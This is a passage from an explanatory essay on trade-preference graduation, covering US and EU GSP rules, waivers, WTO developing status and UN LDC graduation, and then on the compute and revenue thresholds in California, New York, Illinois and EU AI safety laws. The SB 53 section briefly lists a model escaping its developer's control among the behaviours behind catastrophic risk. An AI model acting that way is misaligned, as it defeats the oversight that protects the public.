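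Belarus is a useful comparison because the EU withdrew its preferences in 2007 over labour rights, not because its exporters had become too strong. *The impact of trade preferences removal* (Gnutzmann and Gnutzmann‐Mkrtchyan, 2022) found that trade in the affected products fell by 25% to 27%. The products and years differ from those in the graduation cases, so the comparison is rough. But if the EU's graduation test identified exporters that could do without help, they should have lost clearly less trade than Belarus did, and they seem to have lost more.

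One explanation is that the test selects the products for which the preference has worked best. A preference that builds an export industry is more likely to push a country over a threshold than one that hardly affects sales, so the government tends to withdraw preferences from the industries that depend on them most. Ornelas cites a study by Thelle and colleagues in which European preferences raised exports of the covered products by almost 5% on average, far less than the graduates lost.

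Studies differ on the effects of graduation. Cuyvers and Soeng (2013) examined South-East Asia, China and Latin America and concluded that the EU's graduation of countries with large market shares seemed effective for industrial products. In textiles, it appeared to benefit those countries. The study's data predate the 2014 reform.

Some exporters also reduce their losses by switching to other products. The study of surprise graduations found that exports of closely related products outside the scheme nearly doubled as firms shifted production to them. Hakobyan (2011), an early version of her paper, found some evidence of the same response in the United States. The fall in sales of a graduated product can therefore overstate the loss to the firm that makes it.

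### Who took over the lost sales

Graduation is also supposed to free up market share for poorer exporters that compete with middle-income countries. Hakobyan's results suggest that most of it goes to countries outside the American scheme. By the third year, those countries had gained 29 percentage points of the market for the excluded product, while other beneficiaries had gained seven.

Countries outside the scheme and other beneficiaries both roughly doubled their share of these markets after the exclusions, from averages of 25% and 7% respectively. Buyers seem to have turned to whoever was already supplying them. In GAO's 57 cases, the beneficiaries that gained were also those already shipping the product. A former director of the American scheme told GAO that people wrongly think of preferences as aid that a government can take from one country and give to another.

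### Countries removed for being rich

Income tests can also go wrong, as they did for the Pacific island of Nauru. The President removed Nauru, Bahrain, Bermuda and Brunei because their income per head in 1985 exceeded the legal limit, according to the White House's *Memorandum for the United States Trade Representative*. Nauru's wealth came from phosphate mining, which could not last, and its income later plummeted. By 2013 the World Bank classed it as lower-middle-income, but Blanchard and Hakobyan note that it was still ineligible for American preferences. Its neighbours Fiji, Samoa and Tonga had kept theirs, according to USTR's *Use of U.S. Trade Preferences by Pacific Island Economies*.

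Blanchard and Hakobyan do not explain why Nauru stayed out. One possible reason is that the United States offers preferences only to countries that ask for them, and Nauru may never have asked. Bahrain returned in 1990, after revised statistics showed that its income had not exceeded the limit. Nauru's removal, by contrast, was right on the figures of the time and became wrong later, and no rule required anyone to review it.

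Nauru's income has since risen. It lost its standard European preferences in 2021 after three years as an upper-middle-income country, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to JOIN(2023)34* (2023). RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that under the rule for high-income countries, Nauru would have been due in January 2026 to leave the list of aid recipients kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When an economy is this volatile, a decision based on one year's income can be out of date within a decade.

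### Did graduation make countries open their own markets?

Losing a preference might also have a benefit that export figures do not capture. Ozden and Reinhardt (2005), in *The perversity of preferences*, studied the trade policies of 154 developing countries between 1976 and 2000 and found that countries removed from the American scheme adopted more liberal policies than those that stayed in.

Their explanation begins with exporters' lobbying. In ordinary trade negotiations, a country gains access to foreign markets by opening its own, so its exporters have a reason to campaign against tariffs at home. Under the GSP, exporters already have that access, so they lack this reason. They may even prefer to keep the tariffs, because opening the economy would move workers and capital into exporting and push export sales closer to the level at which they lose the preference.

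Ornelas doubts that the data can settle the matter. Most of the variation is between countries rather than within one country over time, so unobserved differences between countries could explain the result. Hong Kong and Singapore, for example, were open to trade long before they graduated in 1989. Ozden and Reinhardt tried to correct for this by using distance to the United States, alliances with it and other outside factors to predict which countries would receive preferences. But distance also affects how much a country trades, with or without preferences. Ornelas also describes a model by Krishna and Mitra that predicts the opposite result. In that model, better access abroad makes exporting more profitable, so exporters can afford to organise and lobby for open markets at home.

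In *Special and Differential Treatment of Developing Countries in the WTO*, Conconi and Perroni (2015) defend special treatment on different grounds. In their model, a poor country's government would be better off committing to free trade, but firms invest in protected industries and then lobby to keep the protection, so opening the market at once may be politically impossible. A rich country can help by cutting its own tariffs first, on condition that the poor country follows later, as the old investments wear out.

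Conconi and Perroni want the rich country's threat to withdraw access to enforce reform in the country that receives preferences. Ornelas objects that actual preferences do not require the recipient to open its own market. A country can keep its GSP benefits while its market stays closed, and may lose them through graduation if opening up raises its exports. The threat therefore discourages the reform it is meant to enforce.

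### Consequences for the design of a test

A high share of a small market is weak evidence of an exporter's strength, so a share test should not apply below a minimum value of trade. American law already sets such a minimum, but officials may refuse to waive the test for trade below it. An automatic waiver would have preserved preferences in about 130 of Hakobyan's 202 cases.

Hakobyan recommends considering value and market share together. A rule that required exporters to exceed both limits would let a country like the invented Tavara, which passed the dollar ceiling with a small market share, keep its preference. Yet exporters of that size seem to have managed without the preference. It would fit her findings better to end the preference whenever an exporter passes the dollar ceiling, and to add a minimum value to the share test.

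She also recommends using more than one year of data. GAO suggested waiting a second year before ending the preference and letting the exporter apply for a waiver in the meantime. The delay would have shown whether Argentina's olive exports were the start of an industry or the result of a single good season. It would also have given Tavara another year of relief it didn't need.

A government could test how an exporter would do without the preference by raising the tariff in steps, perhaps by a third of the full rate each year, and pausing if sales collapsed. Exporters might then hold back shipments to stop the next increase, so officials would have to check whether buyers had gone elsewhere. Firms would also face years of uncertainty about the final rate. *Trade preferences need predictability*, from the European think tank ECDPM, warns that such uncertainty is likely to undermine the development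 benefits of preferences. Studies of graduates would not capture this harm in full, because they would miss exporters that were deterred from expanding and so never graduated.

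## How trade preferences outlast the need for them

Some exporters lose their trade preferences too early, but others keep them for years after meeting the criteria for losing them, and parts of the trading system have no such criteria. This rarely breaks a rule. The law may allow officials to do nothing, let exporters request an exception, or leave the decision to the country receiving the benefit. Legislators can also raise the threshold before anyone applies it, or let the whole scheme lapse first.

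### When removal depends on an official's decision

The US competitive need limits end a preference automatically unless the President grants a waiver. Officials can also "graduate" a product permanently if they judge that a country no longer needs help selling it. In 1992, according to GAO, the automatic limits kept $6.7 billion of imports from entering duty-free, about 24 times the $276 million excluded by discretionary product graduations.

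One likely reason is that somebody had to ask for a discretionary graduation. GAO found that officials usually acted at the request of American producers. If no American company makes a product, the people who follow it most closely are importers and their foreign suppliers. Both want the preference to continue, so an exporter can become very strong without anyone asking for graduation.

The standard was also vague because the statute does not define "sufficiently competitive", and some petitioners complained to GAO that this allowed subjective decisions. The interagency committee that reviewed petitions published neither its informal guidelines nor the reasons for its decisions. GAO examined 45 cases and found that most petitions were uncontroversial, so officials decided them routinely on their economic merits. The committee referred 15% of the cases to more senior officials, and the higher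 a case went, the more other policy concerns determined the result. Even so, GAO doubted that Congress could write a better definition, because competitiveness seemed to involve too much judgement to express as a number in every case.

The $276 million figure understates the effect of discretion because it leaves out decisions to remove whole countries. Imports under the scheme fell by 45% after the United States chose to remove Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in 1989.

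Presidents have seldom gone that far. Malaysia lost all its American preferences at the start of 1997 because officials considered it sufficiently competitive, although its income was below the level at which removal is compulsory. Turkey lost its preferences on similar grounds in 2019. Thailand never lost all of its preferences, even though GAO had named it alongside Malaysia in 1994 as a country whose exclusions under the competitive need limits were growing quickly. Malaysia was richer, which may explain the different treatment. But Thailand was still in the scheme in 2020, when the United States suspended some of its preferences over workers' rights and market access, according to the Congressional Research Service.

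Discretion has even protected countries that the statute appears to exclude. Members of commodity cartels are generally ineligible, but Blanchard and Hakobyan note that Angola kept its preferences after joining OPEC, the oil exporters' group, in 2007.

### Waivers for exporters over the limit

There are three kinds of waiver.

The de minimis waiver lifts the 50% share limit for products whose total US imports are below a threshold that rises by $500,000 a year. Officials consider the waiver without waiting for an application.

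Another waiver lifts the share limit for products that American firms do not make. In the years that Blanchard and Hakobyan studied, eligibility depended on whether anyone in the United States had been producing a similar or directly competitive product on 1 January 1995. A factory that opened in 1996 did not count, so a foreign exporter could keep the waiver while competing with an American producer. The waiver also leaves poorer countries that sell the same product competing with a dominant exporter that pays no duty.

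The third kind of waiver requires a petition and is the only one that can lift the dollar ceiling. The President decides whether to grant it after considering the likely effect on American industry. Congress has limited imports under these waivers to 30% of all imports under the scheme, and the limit is 15% for the richer beneficiaries and those that already receive a tenth or more of the benefits.

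From 2002 to 2009, about 22% of potential GSP imports in an average year exceeded one of the limits and needed some kind of waiver. Blanchard and Hakobyan found that officials granted waivers in most cases. Their paper gives no overall percentage for the value of trade that kept its benefits, but its charts show the number of cases each year. Each case is one product from one country in one year, so an exporter that stayed over the limit for eight years appears eight times. The yearly counts add up as follows.

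| Cases over a limit, 2002–2009 | Total | Kept the preference | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the 50% share, market small enough for a de minimis waiver | 889 | 829 | 60 |
| Over the 50% share, larger market | 104 | 57 | 47 |
| Over the dollar ceiling | 92 | 53 | 39 |
| All cases | 1,085 | 939 | 146 |

Exporters kept the preference in 87% of cases. Most of these involved small markets, so the waivers prevented many wrongful graduations. The larger cases are harder to defend because, on Hakobyan's evidence, exporters over the dollar ceiling could best manage without the preference. These exporters accounted for most of the trade at stake, and they kept the preference 58% of the time.

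Petitions account for only some of the larger cases. Between 2002 and 2009 the US Trade Representative accepted 50 petitions for these waivers. The government granted 26 and denied 21, and the rest were withdrawn or deferred. Since 110 of the larger cases kept their preference, many must have relied on waivers from earlier years or on the exemption for products not made in the United States. A petitioned waiver has no expiry date, so the exporter keeps the preference until the President decides otherwise.

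Opposition at the public hearing made a large difference. Seven of the nine opposed petitions failed, compared with 14 of the 41 unopposed ones. The opponents were probably American producers, so a petition's success may have depended on whether a rival was organised enough to object.

Exporters also have to be organised to petition. Reviews took more than a year, and the average petition covered about $69 million of trade. Blanchard and Hakobyan suggest that the cost deters many exporters, especially in industries with many small firms, where each would rather let another pay. A single large manufacturer does not have that problem, so the procedure favours the exporters least likely to need it.

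Governments can also use waivers to bargain over other matters. In 1998 the United States refused de minimis waivers for five South African products and petitioned waivers for two more because it objected to South Africa's law on medicine patents. It granted the waivers in 1999 and 2001, without requiring any change in the products, after South Africa reaffirmed its commitment to international patent rules.

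### The 2006 rule for old waivers

In 2006, Congress tried to deal with long-lived waivers by requiring the President to revoke any waiver in force for at least five years if the country's sales of the product exceeded 150% of the dollar ceiling or made up more than 75% of US imports of that product. The change had an immediate effect. That year, exporters outside the small-market category kept their preference in 12 of 32 cases (38%), compared with 60% in the other seven years.

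Under the rule, an exporter can still keep its waiver long after it first counts as competitive. Tavara, the invented bag exporter, first exceeded the ceiling in 2018, with sales of $187 million. Suppose it had obtained a waiver in 2019, the scheme had never lapsed, and its sales had kept growing by 6% a year. In 2024, when the waiver was five years old, Tavara would have sold about $265 million of bags, still below the revocation threshold of $322.5 million (1.5 times that year's ceiling of $215 million). It would not pass the threshold until 2030, 12 years after it first exceeded the ceiling, and would never pass it if its sales stopped growing.

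Exporters valued their waivers. Those that lost one had claimed the preference on 96% of the trade it covered, compared with about 60% for all eligible goods. That does not prove they needed the waivers, since a company that could easily afford a 17.6% tariff would still rather not pay it.

### Raising the ceiling

Legislators can keep strong exporters in a scheme by raising the threshold. A 2024 bill in the House of Representatives, the GSP Reform Act, would have raised the dollar ceiling from $215 million to $500 million. At the existing increase of $5 million a year, it will not reach $500 million until 2081.

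The bill's Republican sponsors wanted to help American companies move their supply chains out of China. A low ceiling makes that harder. The more orders importers switch from Chinese factories to a GSP country, the sooner that country reaches the ceiling and loses its preference. A higher ceiling would let it take over much of the market first.

There was a case for raising the ceiling, but not to $500 million. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1996 and 2024, so adjusting the original $75 million ceiling for inflation would have raised it to about $150 million, well below its existing level. Goods imports roughly quadrupled, which would justify about $300 million. The ceiling would have had to grow by 7% a year since 1996 to reach $500 million.

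The sponsors' reason has little to do with whether an exporter still needs help. A country can be a good alternative to China because its factories are already competitive. Under a $500 million ceiling, Tavara could have kept selling duty-free until 2035, while a small exporter that supplied 60% of American olive imports would still have failed the share test, even though it probably needed the preference more.

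The bill did not become law, and the question became academic for as long as the scheme itself was not in force.

### What a lapse leaves undecided

A fixed expiry date should prevent a preference from outlasting its purpose, because exporters lose the benefit unless legislators renew it. The American scheme lapsed at the end of 2020 and apparently had not been renewed by early December 2026. The September funding law extended the African programme and one for Haiti, Law360 reported. The law, which passed the House by 370 votes to 48, made no substantive changes to the African programme, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

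A lapse ends duty-free treatment without officials deciding who should have it. The annual reviews stopped too, so officials no longer had to decide which exporters had become too competitive or which waivers to revoke. If Congress revived the old scheme unchanged, strong exporters would regain duty-free treatment along with weak ones, and officials would have to catch up on years of missed reviews.

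Congress has often renewed the GSP retroactively. The August 2002 renewal covered the gap since September 2001, and the 2018 renewal covered the gap since the end of 2017, so importers had reason to expect another refund. In December 2020 the customs service told them to keep marking eligible goods with the GSP code so that it could automate refunds if Congress again provided for them. Supporters of the programme estimated that importers paid up to $1.47 billion in duties on these goods between January 2021 and April 2022. A full refund would subsidise sales that exporters had made despite the full tariff.

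The main obstacle to renewal was disagreement in Congress over new conditions on matters such as labour rights, gender equality and the environment, rather than over competitiveness. Some members feared that the cost of meeting these conditions would discourage poor countries from taking part. The Senate passed a bill in June 2021 that would have extended the scheme to the start of 2027, and the House passed one in January 2022 that would have extended it to the end of 2024.

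Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama blocked an earlier renewal of the entire programme on behalf of an American sleeping bag manufacturer, which wanted the United States to end duty-free treatment for competing bags from Bangladesh. The programme lapsed for about ten months in 2011, and the Obama administration removed sleeping bags from it at the start of 2012. The ordinary test, the competitive need limits, could not have removed them because Bangladesh was exempt as a least-developed country.

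A long lapse does provide some evidence that the competitive need limits cannot, because exporters have had to sell without the preference since 2021. A government that revived the scheme could leave out the products that had held their market share. The evidence would be imperfect, because some importers may have paid the duty in the hope of a refund, and the broad tariffs that the United States introduced in 2025 changed the prices of most imports. But it would be a better guide than a list of exclusions from 2020.

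### Countries that declare themselves developing

WTO agreements do not define "developing country", so members decide for themselves whether they are one, though other members can challenge a country's use of particular provisions. The status can bring valuable special treatment. Under the agriculture agreement, a rich country may generally support a crop with trade-distorting subsidies worth up to 5% of the value of its production, and a developing country up to 10%. China accepted a limit of 8.5% when it joined in 2001, so the terms vary even among developing countries.

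The United States proposed an objective test in February 2019. A country would get no special treatment in current or future negotiations if it met any of four conditions: it belonged to the OECD or had begun to join; it belonged to the G20 group of large economies; the World Bank classed it as high-income; or it accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods. American officials argued that letting countries declare themselves developing allowed rich ones such as Singapore and Qatar to claim the same flexibility as some of the poorest.

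China, India, South Africa and several other members defended self-declaration in a joint paper that month. They argued that large national totals conceal low incomes per person and that developing countries have fewer trained officials to negotiate and carry out complex agreements. They also regarded special treatment as part of the WTO's founding bargain and held that rich members could not withdraw it on their own. Rich countries had kept advantages too, including large farm subsidy allowances left over from the 1990s.

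The American criteria did have the weakness their critics identified. India failed the test because it belonged to the G20, although its income per head was only about $2,000 a year. G20 membership and share of world trade show how much a country's policies affect others, which is a reason to bind it by the rules, but they do not show whether it can afford to comply. Self-declaration does not show that either, and it leaves the decision to the government that benefits.

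The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017 and covers customs procedures, works differently. Each developing country sorts the agreement's duties into those it can carry out at once, those that need more time, and those that also need outside help. It proposes its own dates, which then become binding, although it can ask for extensions. Countries still judge their own needs, but they do so duty by duty and have to say when each need will end.

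Several governments have given up part of their special treatment under pressure or in exchange for something else. Taiwan said in 2018 that it would not seek special treatment in future negotiations. Brazil made a similar promise in March 2019, when the United States agreed to support its bid to join the OECD. That July, President Trump threatened to stop recognizing some self-declared developing countries as developing if the WTO did not make progress on the issue within 90 days. Singapore and South Korea gave up future claims to special treatment in the following months. All four governments kept the rights they already had under existing agreements.

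On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that China would also seek no new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese officials said the country still considered itself developing and would keep its existing terms, including its 8.5% limit on farm subsidies. The concession matters if members reach new agreements, for instance on farm subsidies, because the world's largest exporter of goods would no longer ask for easier terms. But the WTO concludes few agreements, so China gave up little in the short term.

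WTO members included reform of special treatment among the subjects they prepared for the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so any country can block a proposed test that it would fail. Members can persuade one another to give up their claims to special treatment one by one, as they have since 2018, but then the countries most determined to keep it are the most likely to do so.

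### A numerical test that governments can postpone

The United Nations has a test for when a country should leave the least-developed category. Its Committee for Development Policy, a panel of independent experts, measures income per head, human assets (mainly health and education) and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally has to meet two of the three graduation criteria at two successive reviews, which are held every three years. The committee can then recommend graduation, but the General Assembly makes the final decision and can change the date.

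Laos, Bangladesh and Nepal were all due to graduate on 24 November 2026, and only Laos did. It had met all three criteria since February 2021, according to an article by a Lao minister and a UN official cited in Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). The Lao government had treated graduation as a national priority since 2000. Members congratulated the country at a WTO committee meeting six days after it graduated (WTO, 2026).

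Bangladesh also comfortably met all three criteria. LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy, gives its income per head as $2,921, more than twice the threshold of $1,346. The country scored 79.4 for human assets, above the minimum of 66, and 23.7 for vulnerability, below the maximum of 32. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) had described the country's margins as "decent" in its monitoring report.

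A new government took office in Dhaka on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day for three more years to prepare for graduation. Bangladesh's preparatory period was originally due to end in 2024, but the country had already received two extra years because of the pandemic. Businesses wanted more time to prepare to lose duty-free access, particularly in clothing and pharmaceuticals. LightCastle Partners argue that Bangladesh was ready to graduate but the timing was bad. That is a reasonable argument for some delay, because the UN's criteria measure long-term weaknesses and may miss a sudden shock.

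Bangladesh asked for an extension to 2029. The committee agreed that outside shocks had made the effects of graduation more uncertain, but it thought "a shorter extension" would serve the country better, according to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). Bangladesh already met the criteria easily, and a longer delay would postpone the benefits of graduation, including the incentive to stop depending on preferences and move into more productive industries. Bangladeshi officials announced that the committee had taken a "positive position" on their request. The committee also wanted progress on domestic reforms during the extra time, according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*.

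On 29 October the General Assembly gave Bangladesh the full three years. bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) describes a voice vote in which no country spoke against the proposal. France, Canada and the European Union supported it while urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister, then president of the Assembly, chaired the session. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that the Assembly also granted Nepal a three-year extension. Both countries are now due to graduate on 24 November 2029.

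All five earlier extensions had been for three years, whatever the country's circumstances. One went to Solomon Islands, which is now due to graduate in December 2027. The United Nations' *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category* granted that extension "on an exceptional basis".

Understandably, nobody objected. Bangladesh had a great deal to lose, while the cost of the delay was spread among competing exporters, foreign producers and governments that would collect less in duties. A delegate who opposed the request would have offended Bangladesh for little visible gain. The numerical criteria determined when the question of graduation arose, but the Assembly could still postpone the date.

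The delay matters most in the EU, where Bangladesh can sell clothing duty-free and is exempt from section graduation while it remains a least-developed country. Under the standard arrangement, its share of the beneficiaries' clothing trade would probably exceed the 37% threshold for section graduation. After Bangladesh leaves the least-developed category in 2029, the EU is likely to allow a further transition period, as it has for São Tomé and Príncipe, so one of the world's largest clothing exporters could keep duty-free access into the 2030s.

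## How AI safety laws exempt smaller developers

In California, New York and the European Union, AI developers lose their exemption from heavier duties when they pass a threshold set in law, and no legislative vote is needed. The EU threshold is based on training compute, and the two states also consider revenue. The laws differ in how far they exempt developers below the threshold and in who may change it.

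### California's two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's database of AI laws includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or starts a training run intended to use that many. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

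A developer below the compute threshold has no obligations under the act, whatever its revenue. For example, a firm with $10 billion in revenue and a model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train is exempt. But later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If the firm used another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to improve the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the firm would become a large frontier developer.

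A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue line is only partly exempt. Many of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed behavior, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

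| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Managing catastrophic risk | Make no materially false or misleading statements about it | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
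| Serious incidents | Report them to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No further duty |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Staff who work on safety | Do not silence or punish those who report serious dangers | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
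| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The requirements in the middle column are weaker because, as the last row shows, only large frontier developers are liable to the act's civil penalties. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident faces no civil penalty under SB 53. Its employees have more power over it than the Attorney General does, because safety staff who suffer retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover their legal fees.

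Graduation also costs a developer less than an exporter. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, while Tavara, the hypothetical bag exporter, faced duties of about $33 million on sales of $187 million. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold must do compliance work and risks some bad publicity, but it can keep selling at the same price.

The revenue test covers the whole corporate group, so a laboratory with $20 million in sales counts as large if a retailer with $10 billion in revenue controls it. A big company cannot qualify for the exemption by putting its model in a small subsidiary, just as an exporter cannot avoid the American product limits by shipping through a third country. The retailer's revenue shows that the group can afford a compliance team, but not that the laboratory has succeeded in AI.

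Because the revenue test uses only the previous year's revenue, a developer can move in and out of the large category. Larkmoor, an invented company that has already trained a frontier model, earns $450 million in 2026, $520 million in 2027 and $480 million in 2028. It is a large frontier developer throughout 2028 but not in 2027 or 2029. A three-year average, about $483 million, would have kept it below the threshold. A developer cannot stop meeting the compute test in this way, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

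### How the revenue line reached $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the cutoff at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the change to this figure among several intended to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

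The extra time a developer gets from the higher threshold depends on how fast its revenue grows. A company whose revenue doubles every year takes a little over two years to get from $100 million to $500 million, while one that grows by 20% a year takes almost nine. The change gives the longest relief to slow-growing companies, which may well be the ones that most need it, but it doesn't distinguish a struggling company from one that grows slowly because it prefers research to sales.

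Legislators also removed a quick way to correct the definition of a covered developer. The earlier bill would have let the Attorney General adjust it by regulation. The final act instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how the Legislature should update the definitions. The department must consider whether they still capture frontier models and "well-resourced" developers, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

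SB 53 requires an annual review of the threshold, but the Legislature need not act on the resulting recommendations. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The revenue test will slowly become stricter unless the Legislature changes it, because the act does not adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation. After ten years of 3% inflation, that threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money. By contrast, the American ceiling on duty-free imports rises by $5 million a year. The compute threshold is also fixed. Cheaper hardware will let more companies reach it, but better methods may let developers build strong models without reaching it.

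### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply the same two thresholds from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

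The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), measured spending instead of revenue. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A model normally counted as frontier only if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and its own compute cost more than $100 million. The bill valued compute at average published cloud prices, so a company with cheap hardware of its own could not report a lower figure.

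The earlier version also covered some much cheaper models. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The earlier version counted a model distilled from a frontier model as frontier itself if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final law has no such rule, so a distilled model counts only if its training uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

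The two tests cover different companies. A research laboratory that had spent $150 million training one model and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the first version, but is not one under the final version. The first version did not cover a software company with $2 billion in revenue and a frontier model that cost $80 million to train, but the final version does. The spending test also covered fewer new models as compute became cheaper. If cloud prices halved, a training run that cost $140 million would cost $70 million, and a new model of the same size would no longer count. Total past spending cannot fall, however, so a developer that had become large would have stayed large.

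The final text of New York's RAISE Act, *S. 8828*, mostly copies California's duties but omits the whistleblower protections. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The final text also drops the first version's ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

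New York will also publish a list of its graduates, the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Every large frontier developer must file, renew its statement at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. California has no equivalent. Competitors and journalists can use the list to see who is missing, which matters because each developer decides for itself whether it has to file. A developer that fails to file when required can be fined $1,000 a day.

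The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. This exemption has no end date and no limit on compute or revenue. It ends only where the work stops being academic research. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 has no similar exemption.

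Gluck also contrasts California, which relies on recommendations, with New York, which lets its regulator make rules. The difference is smaller for the thresholds, because New York's act does not expressly let the regulator change the compute or revenue figures. The regulator may write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028 its annual reports can recommend amendments, but the legislature would have to pass them.

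Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The heaviest duties again fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers that are already large therefore have about 18 months from the signing to prepare for those duties.

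Three states now use the same revenue threshold, although the consequences of exceeding it vary. A shared threshold saves developers from tracking three definitions. It may also make each legislature reluctant to lower its own, since the first state to do so would be the only one to burden companies with revenue between the old and new thresholds.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has no revenue test for the most powerful models. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure, has such capabilities. This presumption would cover the model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that is exempt from SB 53, whoever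 built it, because its training used nine times the European threshold.

Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A start-up with 20 employees that trains such a model must meet all these requirements.

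The provider, meaning the company responsible for the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission agrees, the result resembles a trade waiver, because the model keeps its exemption despite having passed the threshold. But the Commission bases its decision on the model's characteristics, whereas American officials deciding on a petitioned waiver consider the likely effect on domestic industry.

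The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. The American President has a similar power to remove a country from trade preferences if it is sufficiently competitive, even though its income is below the compulsory line. The AI Act gives officials a longer list of criteria than the trade statute does. A provider that has new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a model six months after its designation.

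The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation when better algorithms or hardware require it. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Neither California's Department of Technology nor New York's new office has this power.

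Open-source developers have a separate exemption. A company that publishes its model's weights, or parameters, and releases the model under a free and open licence does not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare information for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If a company openly releases one model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and then a successor trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it loses the exemption for the successor unless it persuades the Commission that the successor does not pose systemic risk. It keeps the exemption for the older model, much as an exporter can lose its preference for bags and keep it for wallets.

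Smaller firms get some relief elsewhere in the act, mostly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They can use simpler technical documentation and have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision. The maximum fine for a prohibited use of AI is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small or medium-sized firm it is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €1.4 million instead of €35 million. This lower limit does not apply to the separate fines for providers of general-purpose models.

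Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A growing firm normally keeps this status, and the relief that comes with it, until it has exceeded the limits for two consecutive accounting periods, but Larkmoor would get no such allowance in California.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to small mid-caps in its digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Small mid-caps are firms that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The proposal was meant to soften the jump in obligations when a firm grows. Like California's higher revenue line, it would let firms between the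 two sets of limits keep their relief for longer. It would not exempt firms of any size from the duties for models with systemic risk.

### Attempts to override the state laws

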